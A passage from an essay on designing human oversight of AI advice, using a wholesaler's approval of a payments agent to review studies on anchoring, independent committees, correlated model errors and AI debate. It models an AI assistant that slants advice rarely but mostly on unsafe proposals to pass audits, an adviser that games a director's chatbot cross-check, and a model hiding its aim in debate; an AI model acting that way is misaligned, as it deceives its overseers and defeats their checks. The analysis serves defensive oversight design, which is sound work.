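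In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a group sees an AI's answer before or after its own discussion. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, some working alone with an AI and others in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, 13 right and 6 wrong, and the first nine were all right to build the students' trust. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. "Group-first" teams then had a minute to agree on an answer, saw the AI's, and had another minute to settle on a final one. "AI-first" teams saw the AI's answer before a two-minute discussion.

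| | Members' private answers, combined | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group-first teams | 50.0% correct | 75.0% correct |
| AI-first teams | 57.9% correct | 78.9% correct |

The AI alone scored 68.4%, and students who worked alone with it scored 69.1%. In the group-first teams, discussion cut wrong answers from 38 to 32, and the AI's advice then cut them to 19. These teams were less likely than the AI-first teams to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that a team that has already agreed becomes reluctant to listen to the AI.

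The experiment is far too small to settle which order is better. The paper reports six teams, but its statistics imply seven, four of them group-first. With so few answers, chance could easily produce a gap of four points. The AI-first teams also had twice as long to discuss the advice. And since every student answered alone first, the experiment doesn't show what happens when people see the AI's answer before forming any view.

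*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answers. Another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate mistake written in polished language.

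When the advice was misleading, people who judged first gave the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for people who saw the AI's advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. On those figures, judging first would improve results overall if more than about 6% of the advice were misleading. But the trial couldn't rule out a loss of around 12 points with good advice, rather than one, which would raise that threshold to over 40%.

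People who judged a case before seeing the advice could still be misled by it. In 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice, they started with the right answer and then abandoned it, which means they gave up at least one in six of the right answers they had started with. A separate committee that never sees the advice can't be misled by it.

### When the AI sees the human answer

Doctors in an American trial did no better when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their own opinion first, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw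 the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. This fits Yan's result for good advice, since the AI scored 87% by itself and the doctors had little to gain from resisting it.

In the trial, the AI also anchored on doctors' answers. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, without seeing any doctor's answers, it included all three only 3% of the time. Some of the agreement therefore probably came from the AI repeating the doctor's diagnoses rather than reaching them independently.

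A director could easily tell her assistant that she is inclined to approve and then ask what it thinks, but its agreement would mean little. She should ask for its analysis in a fresh conversation before mentioning her own view. Likewise, the directors' assistants should not see the verdict of the committee without AI until they have produced their own analysis.

### Errors that never cause a disagreement

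Another way to save time is to show people the AI's answer only if it differs from theirs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When people judged first and saw the AI's answer only if they disagreed with it, they switched in 43.6% of those cases, and their final answers were right 93.2% of the time. That was not significantly better than when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

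In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the method didn't prompt a second look, because people had already made the same mistake and there was no disagreement. Agreement discourages checking even when people do hear the AI's answer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, people changed their answer in 45.7% of trials where an AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. They took 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after an agreement.

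The two committees can miss the same risk, so the auditor should re-examine some of the decisions on which they agree. For example, if both approve the payments agent because neither thought to ask about forged invoices, comparing their decisions will give everyone false reassurance.

### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

The best evidence for separate verdicts is *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which re-used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or an offender would be rearrested. It compared people who had received AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judged separately. If they disagreed, a second person decided, also without AI advice. The separate procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

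The approach with an independent tiebreaker did better because people tend to stick with their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker who didn't know what the AI had answered sided with the AI 71% of the time.

The separate procedure did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, and those cases matter more to a board worried about steered advice. Advised people kept their own right answer against a wrong AI 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because the AI tended to fail on cases that people also found hard. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the separate procedure's gains in those cases outweighed its losses. The losses could outweigh the gains if an AI was wrong mainly when a mistake would do serious harm.

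These studies are only loosely comparable to the two committees. Berger and colleagues gave the AI its own vote, whereas the wholesaler's aided committee is made up of people who can question their assistant. The AI in these studies also gave short classifications and wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A steered assistant might make mistakes that people could easily catch, or it might give slanted advice only in cases where they couldn't tell.

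### How much steering the arrangement can withstand

An example with invented numbers shows what the second committee adds. Suppose the unaided committee errs on 20% of proposals: it approves one unsafe proposal in five and refuses one safe proposal in five. The aided committee errs on 10% when its advice is honest, but steered advice makes it approve 90% of unsafe proposals. If the advice is steered in a share s of unsafe cases, the aided committee's rate of false approvals is

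0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s = 0.10 + 0.80s.

This reaches the unaided committee's 20% at s = 12.5%. Above that, the committee with AI approves more unsafe proposals than the one without.

An assistant can slant its advice rarely overall but often on unsafe proposals, and the rate on unsafe proposals is the one that matters. Suppose 10 proposals in 100 are unsafe, and the assistant slants its advice on two of those and is honest about the other 98. An auditor who reviewed all its advice would find 98% of it honest. But the assistant slanted its advice on 20% of the unsafe proposals (s = 20%), so the aided committee would approve 26% of them.

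The table shows what happens under different rules if the committees' errors are independent and the advice on safe proposals is always honest. The tiebreaker is a third committee, also without AI and also wrong 20% of the time.

| Rule | False approvals, honest advice | False approvals, advice steered in every unsafe case | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided committee decides | 20% | 20% | 20% |
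| Aided committee decides | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 2% | 18% | 28% |
| Either may approve | 28% | 92% | 2% |
| Third committee breaks ties | 7% | 33% | 7% |

Requiring both committees to approve gives strong protection. Even if the AI's advice is steered in every unsafe case, the committee without AI still stops four in five unsafe proposals. But the company also refuses 28% of safe proposals, because either committee can block one by mistake.

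The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, since both committees read the same paper and may know equally little about fraud. With an error correlation of 0.5 and honest advice, the rate at which both wrongly approve is

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 8%,

which is four times as high. When the aided committee approves an unsafe proposal, the other one now does the same 80% of the time instead of 20%. False refusals fall to 22%, because the committees more often make that mistake on the same proposals too.

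Correlation is also a problem for the tie-breaking rule, which looks best in the table if the advice is honest. In their paper on the hybrid confirmation tree, Berger and colleagues point out that people's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than they resemble a machine's. A third group of retired accountants might therefore repeat the second group's mistakes.

The assumption that steered advice produces a 90% approval rate is severe but not absurd. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced. If steered advice made the aided committee approve 55% of unsafe proposals, close to the experienced radiologists' error rate, the break-even value of s would rise from 12.5% to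 about 22%. The comparison is only rough because the radiologists chose among several categories.

Whether the second committee is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose, as before, that the payments agent has a 10% chance of a serious weakness, a sound agent saves £120,000 and a flawed one loses £2 million. With honest advice and independent errors, the aided committee alone gains the wholesaler

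(0.9 × 0.90 × £120,000) − (0.1 × 0.10 × £2,000,000) = £77,200

on average. If both committees must approve, the figure is

(0.9 × 0.72 × £120,000) − (0.1 × 0.02 × £2,000,000) = £73,760.

So with honest advice, the second committee leaves the company slightly worse off, even if its members work for nothing. But each percentage point of steering in unsafe cases costs the company £1,600 if it uses only the aided committee, and only £320 if it uses both. The second committee starts to save the company money at s = 2.7%, well before the aided committee becomes worse than the second at stopping unsafe proposals.

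### Team A and Team B

The American government tried something similar in 1976, with human analysts on both sides. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. It proposed that a rival group check whether the same secret data supported a different conclusion. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the idea off in 1975. His successor, George Bush, agreed to it the next year.

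Team A was the agencies' own analysts, who were already writing their annual estimate. Team B was three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the two sides had only occasional contact while drafting and then met formally three times to argue. The wholesaler would follow the same basic procedure.

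The advisory board that thought the estimates too low also helped choose the people who would challenge them. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel on Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and the retired general Daniel Graham among those present, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary. The Senate committee found that this panel represented only one segment of opinion, so "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

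The panel's report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), was independent of the agencies' estimate, but this didn't make it accurate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than 250. When the panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that one might already exist unnoticed. A committee of people who distrust AI could reason the same way and treat a trial that found no faults as a sign that the payments agent was hiding them, and sometimes they would be right. Each committee should write down beforehand what evidence would lead it to approve, to guard against a suspicion that nothing could disprove.

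Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted parts of the report in *From the Archives 5.1* (2025) and argued that some of the faults Team B found, such as judging each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, persist in American assessments today. The Senate committee also accepted some of Team B's criticisms, though it did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. A rival panel can correctly identify weaknesses in another group's method and still reach a wrong conclusion.

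The two technical panels were more successful. The Senate committee described real give-and-take between these panels and the agencies, while the argument over Soviet objectives was more heated and settled less. This is a reason to ask the wholesaler's committees narrow questions, such as whether the agent would pay a supplier whose bank details had just changed, as well as the general question of whether to approve.

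Other mistakes in 1976 are easier to avoid. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. A written exchange would have been less lopsided. The objectives panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although its job was to produce an alternative to the current one. Garbled, one-sided details leaked to the press. The Senate committee wanted outside challenges to continue, but with a broader range of members and closer supervision.

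At the wholesaler, then, the finance director shouldn't choose the unaided committee, since she wants the proposal to pass. The clerks whose jobs are at risk shouldn't choose it either. Both sides could agree on a list of qualified people, and the company secretary could draw four names from it.

### Cost, delay and the pressure to stop

If each of the four members works for three eight-hour days at £75 an hour, the second committee costs £7,200. In the worked example, this raises the break-even level of steering from 2.7% to about 8%. Delay may cost more. If the £120,000 is a year's saving, each month of waiting loses £10,000 when the agent is sound. A tiebreaker would add to both costs, and in *Beyond AI advice* people needed one in 20% to 49% of cases.

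The members also have a reason to do the job badly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that people can rationally accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because working it out takes effort. Suppose a director values a right answer at £100, would be right 85% of the time by herself, and has an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Thinking for herself is worth £5 more to her on average than accepting the assistant's answer, so she'll accept it if avoiding the effort is worth more than £5 to her. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. The wholesaler could pay the unaided committee for finding faults that the auditor had planted in the records, but paying for every objection would only encourage refusals.

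The unaided committee's record will tend to count against it. In the worked example with honest advice and independent errors, the committees disagree on 26% of proposals, and the aided committee is right in 69% of those disagreements. If better AI reduced the aided committee's error rate to 2%, it would be right in 92% of them. After a few years, the directors would remember the unaided committee mainly for holding up good proposals. But the unaided committee exists to guard against dishonest advice, so its record from years of honest advice is a poor measure of its value.

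As the gap in accuracy widens, though, an absolute veto becomes harder to justify. If the aided committee is wrong only 2% of the time, requiring both committees to approve would still block about 22% of safe proposals, nearly all because of the unaided committee's mistakes. The board could then require an investigation instead of allowing a veto, and use the full procedure only for large and hard-to-reverse expansions of authority. For smaller ones, the directors could judge first and consult their AI assistants afterwards.

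Even the cheaper version may help with public trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people disliked doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the AI's. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less. The wholesaler's suppliers might likewise object less to a board that could show what it had concluded without AI.

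A board under pressure to save time will probably drop the unaided committee gradually, first for routine votes, then for urgent ones. Abolishing that committee would let AI act with less human approval, so the company could treat abolition as an expansion of AI's authority and require both committees to agree to it.

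## Taking advice from several AI systems and from people

A second committee costs money and takes time. A board could instead let its directors use AI but forbid them to rely on a single system. At the wholesaler, each director might ask models from three companies the same questions about the payments agent, and the board might also hire a fraud investigator. This helps more when the advisers make different mistakes.

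### An experiment with one, three or five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how 348 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, used advice from a panel of AIs. Each person judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each case, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models that were each right in 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

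People working alone were right about 64% of the time. In the income task, they reached 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median score rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. Panel size made no clear difference in the reoffending task. People did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one in any task.

If the advisers had made unrelated mistakes, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The participants' accuracy was well below that. The models were all trained on the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some mistakes, and people didn't always follow the majority.

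People relied on the advice much more when the panel agreed, but the panel's size made little difference. On questions about incomes, people switched to the answer of a unanimous panel of three 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the panel was split. Switching helped when the panel was right, but when it was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one.

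In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. A three-to-two split left people less confident and no more accurate than before they read the advice. So one honest adviser might stop several slanted ones from persuading the board, provided the directors hear the dissent and not just a summary of the majority view. But anyone can run many copies of a model, and Tsuchiya and Baba warn that this makes an artificial majority much easier to create than with human advisers.

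### What five similar opinions are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of advisers loses by making similar mistakes. Suppose that n equally accurate advisers each estimate the agent's yearly savings, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If σ² is the variance of one adviser's error (the average squared miss, when the adviser has no consistent slant), the variance of the group's average is

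σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 give the board the equivalent of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47 independent opinions. Adding more advisers with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/0.6, or 1.67.

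A sixth model of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent opinions only from 1.47 to 1.50. A human expert as accurate as one model, but with errors unrelated to the models' errors, would raise it to about 2.5. To get the full benefit, the board would have to count the five models together as about one and a half opinions and the expert as one. If it gave all six advisers an equal say, the effective number would be 2.0.

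The same loss affects yes-or-no advice. In the earlier payments example, one independent adviser's recommendation to approve cut the chance of a serious weakness from 10% to 2.3%. If a second adviser of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, also recommended approval, the chance would fall to 0.5%. If the two advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would fall only to 1.6%.

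The formula covers errors that vary from case to case, but averaging does not reduce a bias that every adviser shares. If five models all estimate a 10% risk at 5%, their average is also 5%. A shared bias is a real possibility here, since all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested leaned toward AI.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be wrong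 when they all agreed. Reasoning step by step made the models' errors more alike.

That test counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so a defensible reading that models share and most people reject would count as a shared mistake. But a second test, with more definite answers, gave nearly the same result, with nine models worth 2.0.

Larger collections of models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored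 90.5% alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't reliably identify which one.

Forecasts seem to be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually reported for human forecasters. This doesn't mean that the models share 77% of their faults, and some of the correlation is unavoidable because everyone gets surprising events wrong. Still, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen.

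Correlations between pairs of advisers can also understate how often every adviser is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations predicted. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A board cares most about these cases because no adviser would warn it of the mistake.

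Models may make similar mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar designs, and refine them with similar human feedback. Developers may also pass on one model's mistakes by training another on text it wrote, either deliberately or because such text is now common on the web. Spiro suggests the first three causes but could not separate their effects. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or of similar size, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes may therefore become more similar as models improve, although better models make fewer of them.

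### When an adviser can predict the chatbot's answer

If a director checks official advice against her own chatbot, her institution's adviser could get around that check. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows mathematically how this could happen. The adviser can put the same question to the same chatbot, see roughly what the director will hear, and shift its own advice the other way.

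For example, suppose the agent would save £120,000 a year, but the vendor supplies the board's official assistant and wants a director to believe the figure is £150,000. Her own estimate is £120,000, and she averages all the figures she has. If she never uses a chatbot, the assistant tells her £180,000, which makes the average £150,000. If she always uses one, and it correctly answers £120,000, the assistant tells her £210,000 instead, and the average is still £150,000.

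The assistant does worse when it can't tell whether she will consult the chatbot. If she consults it half the time, the assistant's best choice is about £189,000, which leaves her at £155,000 when she doesn't consult the chatbot and £143,000 when she does. In this example, the assistant's average miss is largest when she consults the chatbot 60% of the time.

This theory has not been tested in an experiment, and it assumes that the director takes every figure at face value. Most people would question an estimate of £210,000 beside two of £120,000, so a cautious adviser would exaggerate less. An honest adviser might also use the tactic to correct for a chatbot's error. If chatbots usually overstated savings, the finance director could understate them in her paper to compensate. A committee working without AI would then read a figure that was too low, with nothing to offset it.

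The wholesaler could make the tactic harder by choosing the second adviser at random, after the official advice is in writing. The directors should also ask for the calculation behind each figure instead of averaging the figures, because the adviser exploits averaging.

### Rival models and older models

Using a model from a rival developer removes one important source of shared error, the influence of a single company, because the agent's vendor can't train a competitor's model to favour its product. Anthropic's release reviews, in which Claude checks the evidence about Claude, lack this protection. The rival may have its own reasons to criticise the agent, but the board can at least consider both companies' arguments.

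Rival models still share public training text and similar methods, so consulting several of them does less to prevent honest mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 openly available models and used their internal activity to judge which claims each model took to be true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models' internal activity was read with another method. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of judges to 1.9.

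An older model should err less like the newest ones, going by the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and similarity. It also makes more mistakes. Suppose that two new models each miss 10% of forged invoices and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both will miss the same forgery 6.4% of the time. If the board replaces one of them with an older model that misses 25%, and whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the new model's, both will miss

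0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.4%

of forgeries. Halving the correlation has gained the board nothing. The older model may also come from the same developer as the new one and have learned from much of the same text, and neither may know about a fraud that criminals invented last month. An older model is more useful against a hidden aim that entered the newer one during its training, as long as the older one doesn't have that aim too.

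### Assigned critics and debates

A board can also tell a model to argue against approval. People are often poor at this. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research which found that people who play devil's advocate struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and that constantly opposing colleagues is unpleasant. In one earlier experiment, an AI devil's advocate made groups examine information more carefully and improved their decisions under the right conditions.

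Models may have a similar weakness, though. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. If a model favors AI, it may make a weaker case against the payments agent than for it. The board could have two different models each argue both sides in turn, which would show whether the case for approval was stronger or was just argued by the more persuasive model.

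Debate is a more formal version of the same idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with non-experts, using debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, where a single AI argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

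The first group started below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure that about half the participants held a false belief about the subject. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, an alarming error rate for a board. Combining the separate votes of small groups worked better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. So the wholesaler's directors might do well to vote privately as soon as they have read the arguments.

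An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on subjects such as medicine and contract law, and let them question a model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's own first answers were right 75% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most to a board worried about bad advice, the people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the other group, though their probability estimates were slightly worse overall.

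People who caught the model's mistakes often did so by questioning it in several ways until it contradicted itself. A director could do the same with her assistant, for example by asking in separate conversations what the trial showed about changed bank details and what the trial failed to test.

Another model could judge the debate, but debate may not make every model a more accurate judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after debates about disputed factual claims, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and models told to adopt human-like personas were right up to 78.5% of the time. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but gave most other models no clear benefit. Panels of seven AI judges improved by discussing a debate when the judges came from several developers, but not when they were all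 copies of one model. The mixed panels had also received more varied personas, so the mix of developers may not explain the whole difference.

Earlier trials reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped more when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The wholesaler is in a similar position, because models can search all 18,000 trial payments and no director will. Each debater could cite particular records, and an auditor could look them up. But debate can't supply an argument that neither side knows. Two copies of a model will both leave out a kind of fraud that is missing from their training, and if the model has an aim of its own, the copy arguing for refusal may withhold its strongest arguments.

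### Human experts who have seen no AI output

Experts who form their opinions without AI are the advisers most likely to make different mistakes. At a correlation of 0.2, the middle of Spiro's range for human forecasters, five of them are equivalent to 2.8 independent advisers. Kohli estimates that groups of people are about twice as independent as the panel of models was, but had to assume that the people were interchangeable. An adviser would also find it harder to predict a human expert's unpublished opinion than a chatbot's.

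People and models still share some errors, because models learned from what people wrote. Spiro found that the biases of models and human forecasters followed similar patterns across subjects even before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five subjects). A fraud investigator and a chatbot may both expect forgers to behave as the textbooks describe. The investigator will also miss a payment that an AI grader left out of the file.

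AI may also influence the experts through search results and colleagues. Spiro looked for such an influence in a forecasting community's predictions around the time ChatGPT appeared and found no clear sign of it, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. These skilled forecasters may also be less likely to copy a chatbot than a busy consultant.

Human experts have interests too. The fraud investigator may earn more if the company keeps its manual checks, and an accountant recommended by the vendor may want the next referral. A board with money for only one human adviser should choose someone with no stake in the vote and give that person the original records, even if a better-known expert is willing to comment on the AI's summary.

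### Testing a panel before relying on it

The wholesaler can test how similar its advisers are. An auditor could hide 100 forged invoices among real ones and give them to three models and the fraud investigator. If each model misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, all three should miss the same forgery about once (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.8). If all three miss the same 12, the second and third models together catch only 8 of the 20 that the first missed. The investigator's value would then depend more on how many of those 12 they catch than on how many they catch in total.

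Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works even when nobody knows the right answers. The board picks two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "the agent paid more than half of the forged invoices" and "the agent paid half or fewer", and asks each model to judge them in separate conversations. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and two models that accept both have made the same one. Depending on the test, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their answers. It can't catch wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and a steered adviser would probably avoid contradicting itself.
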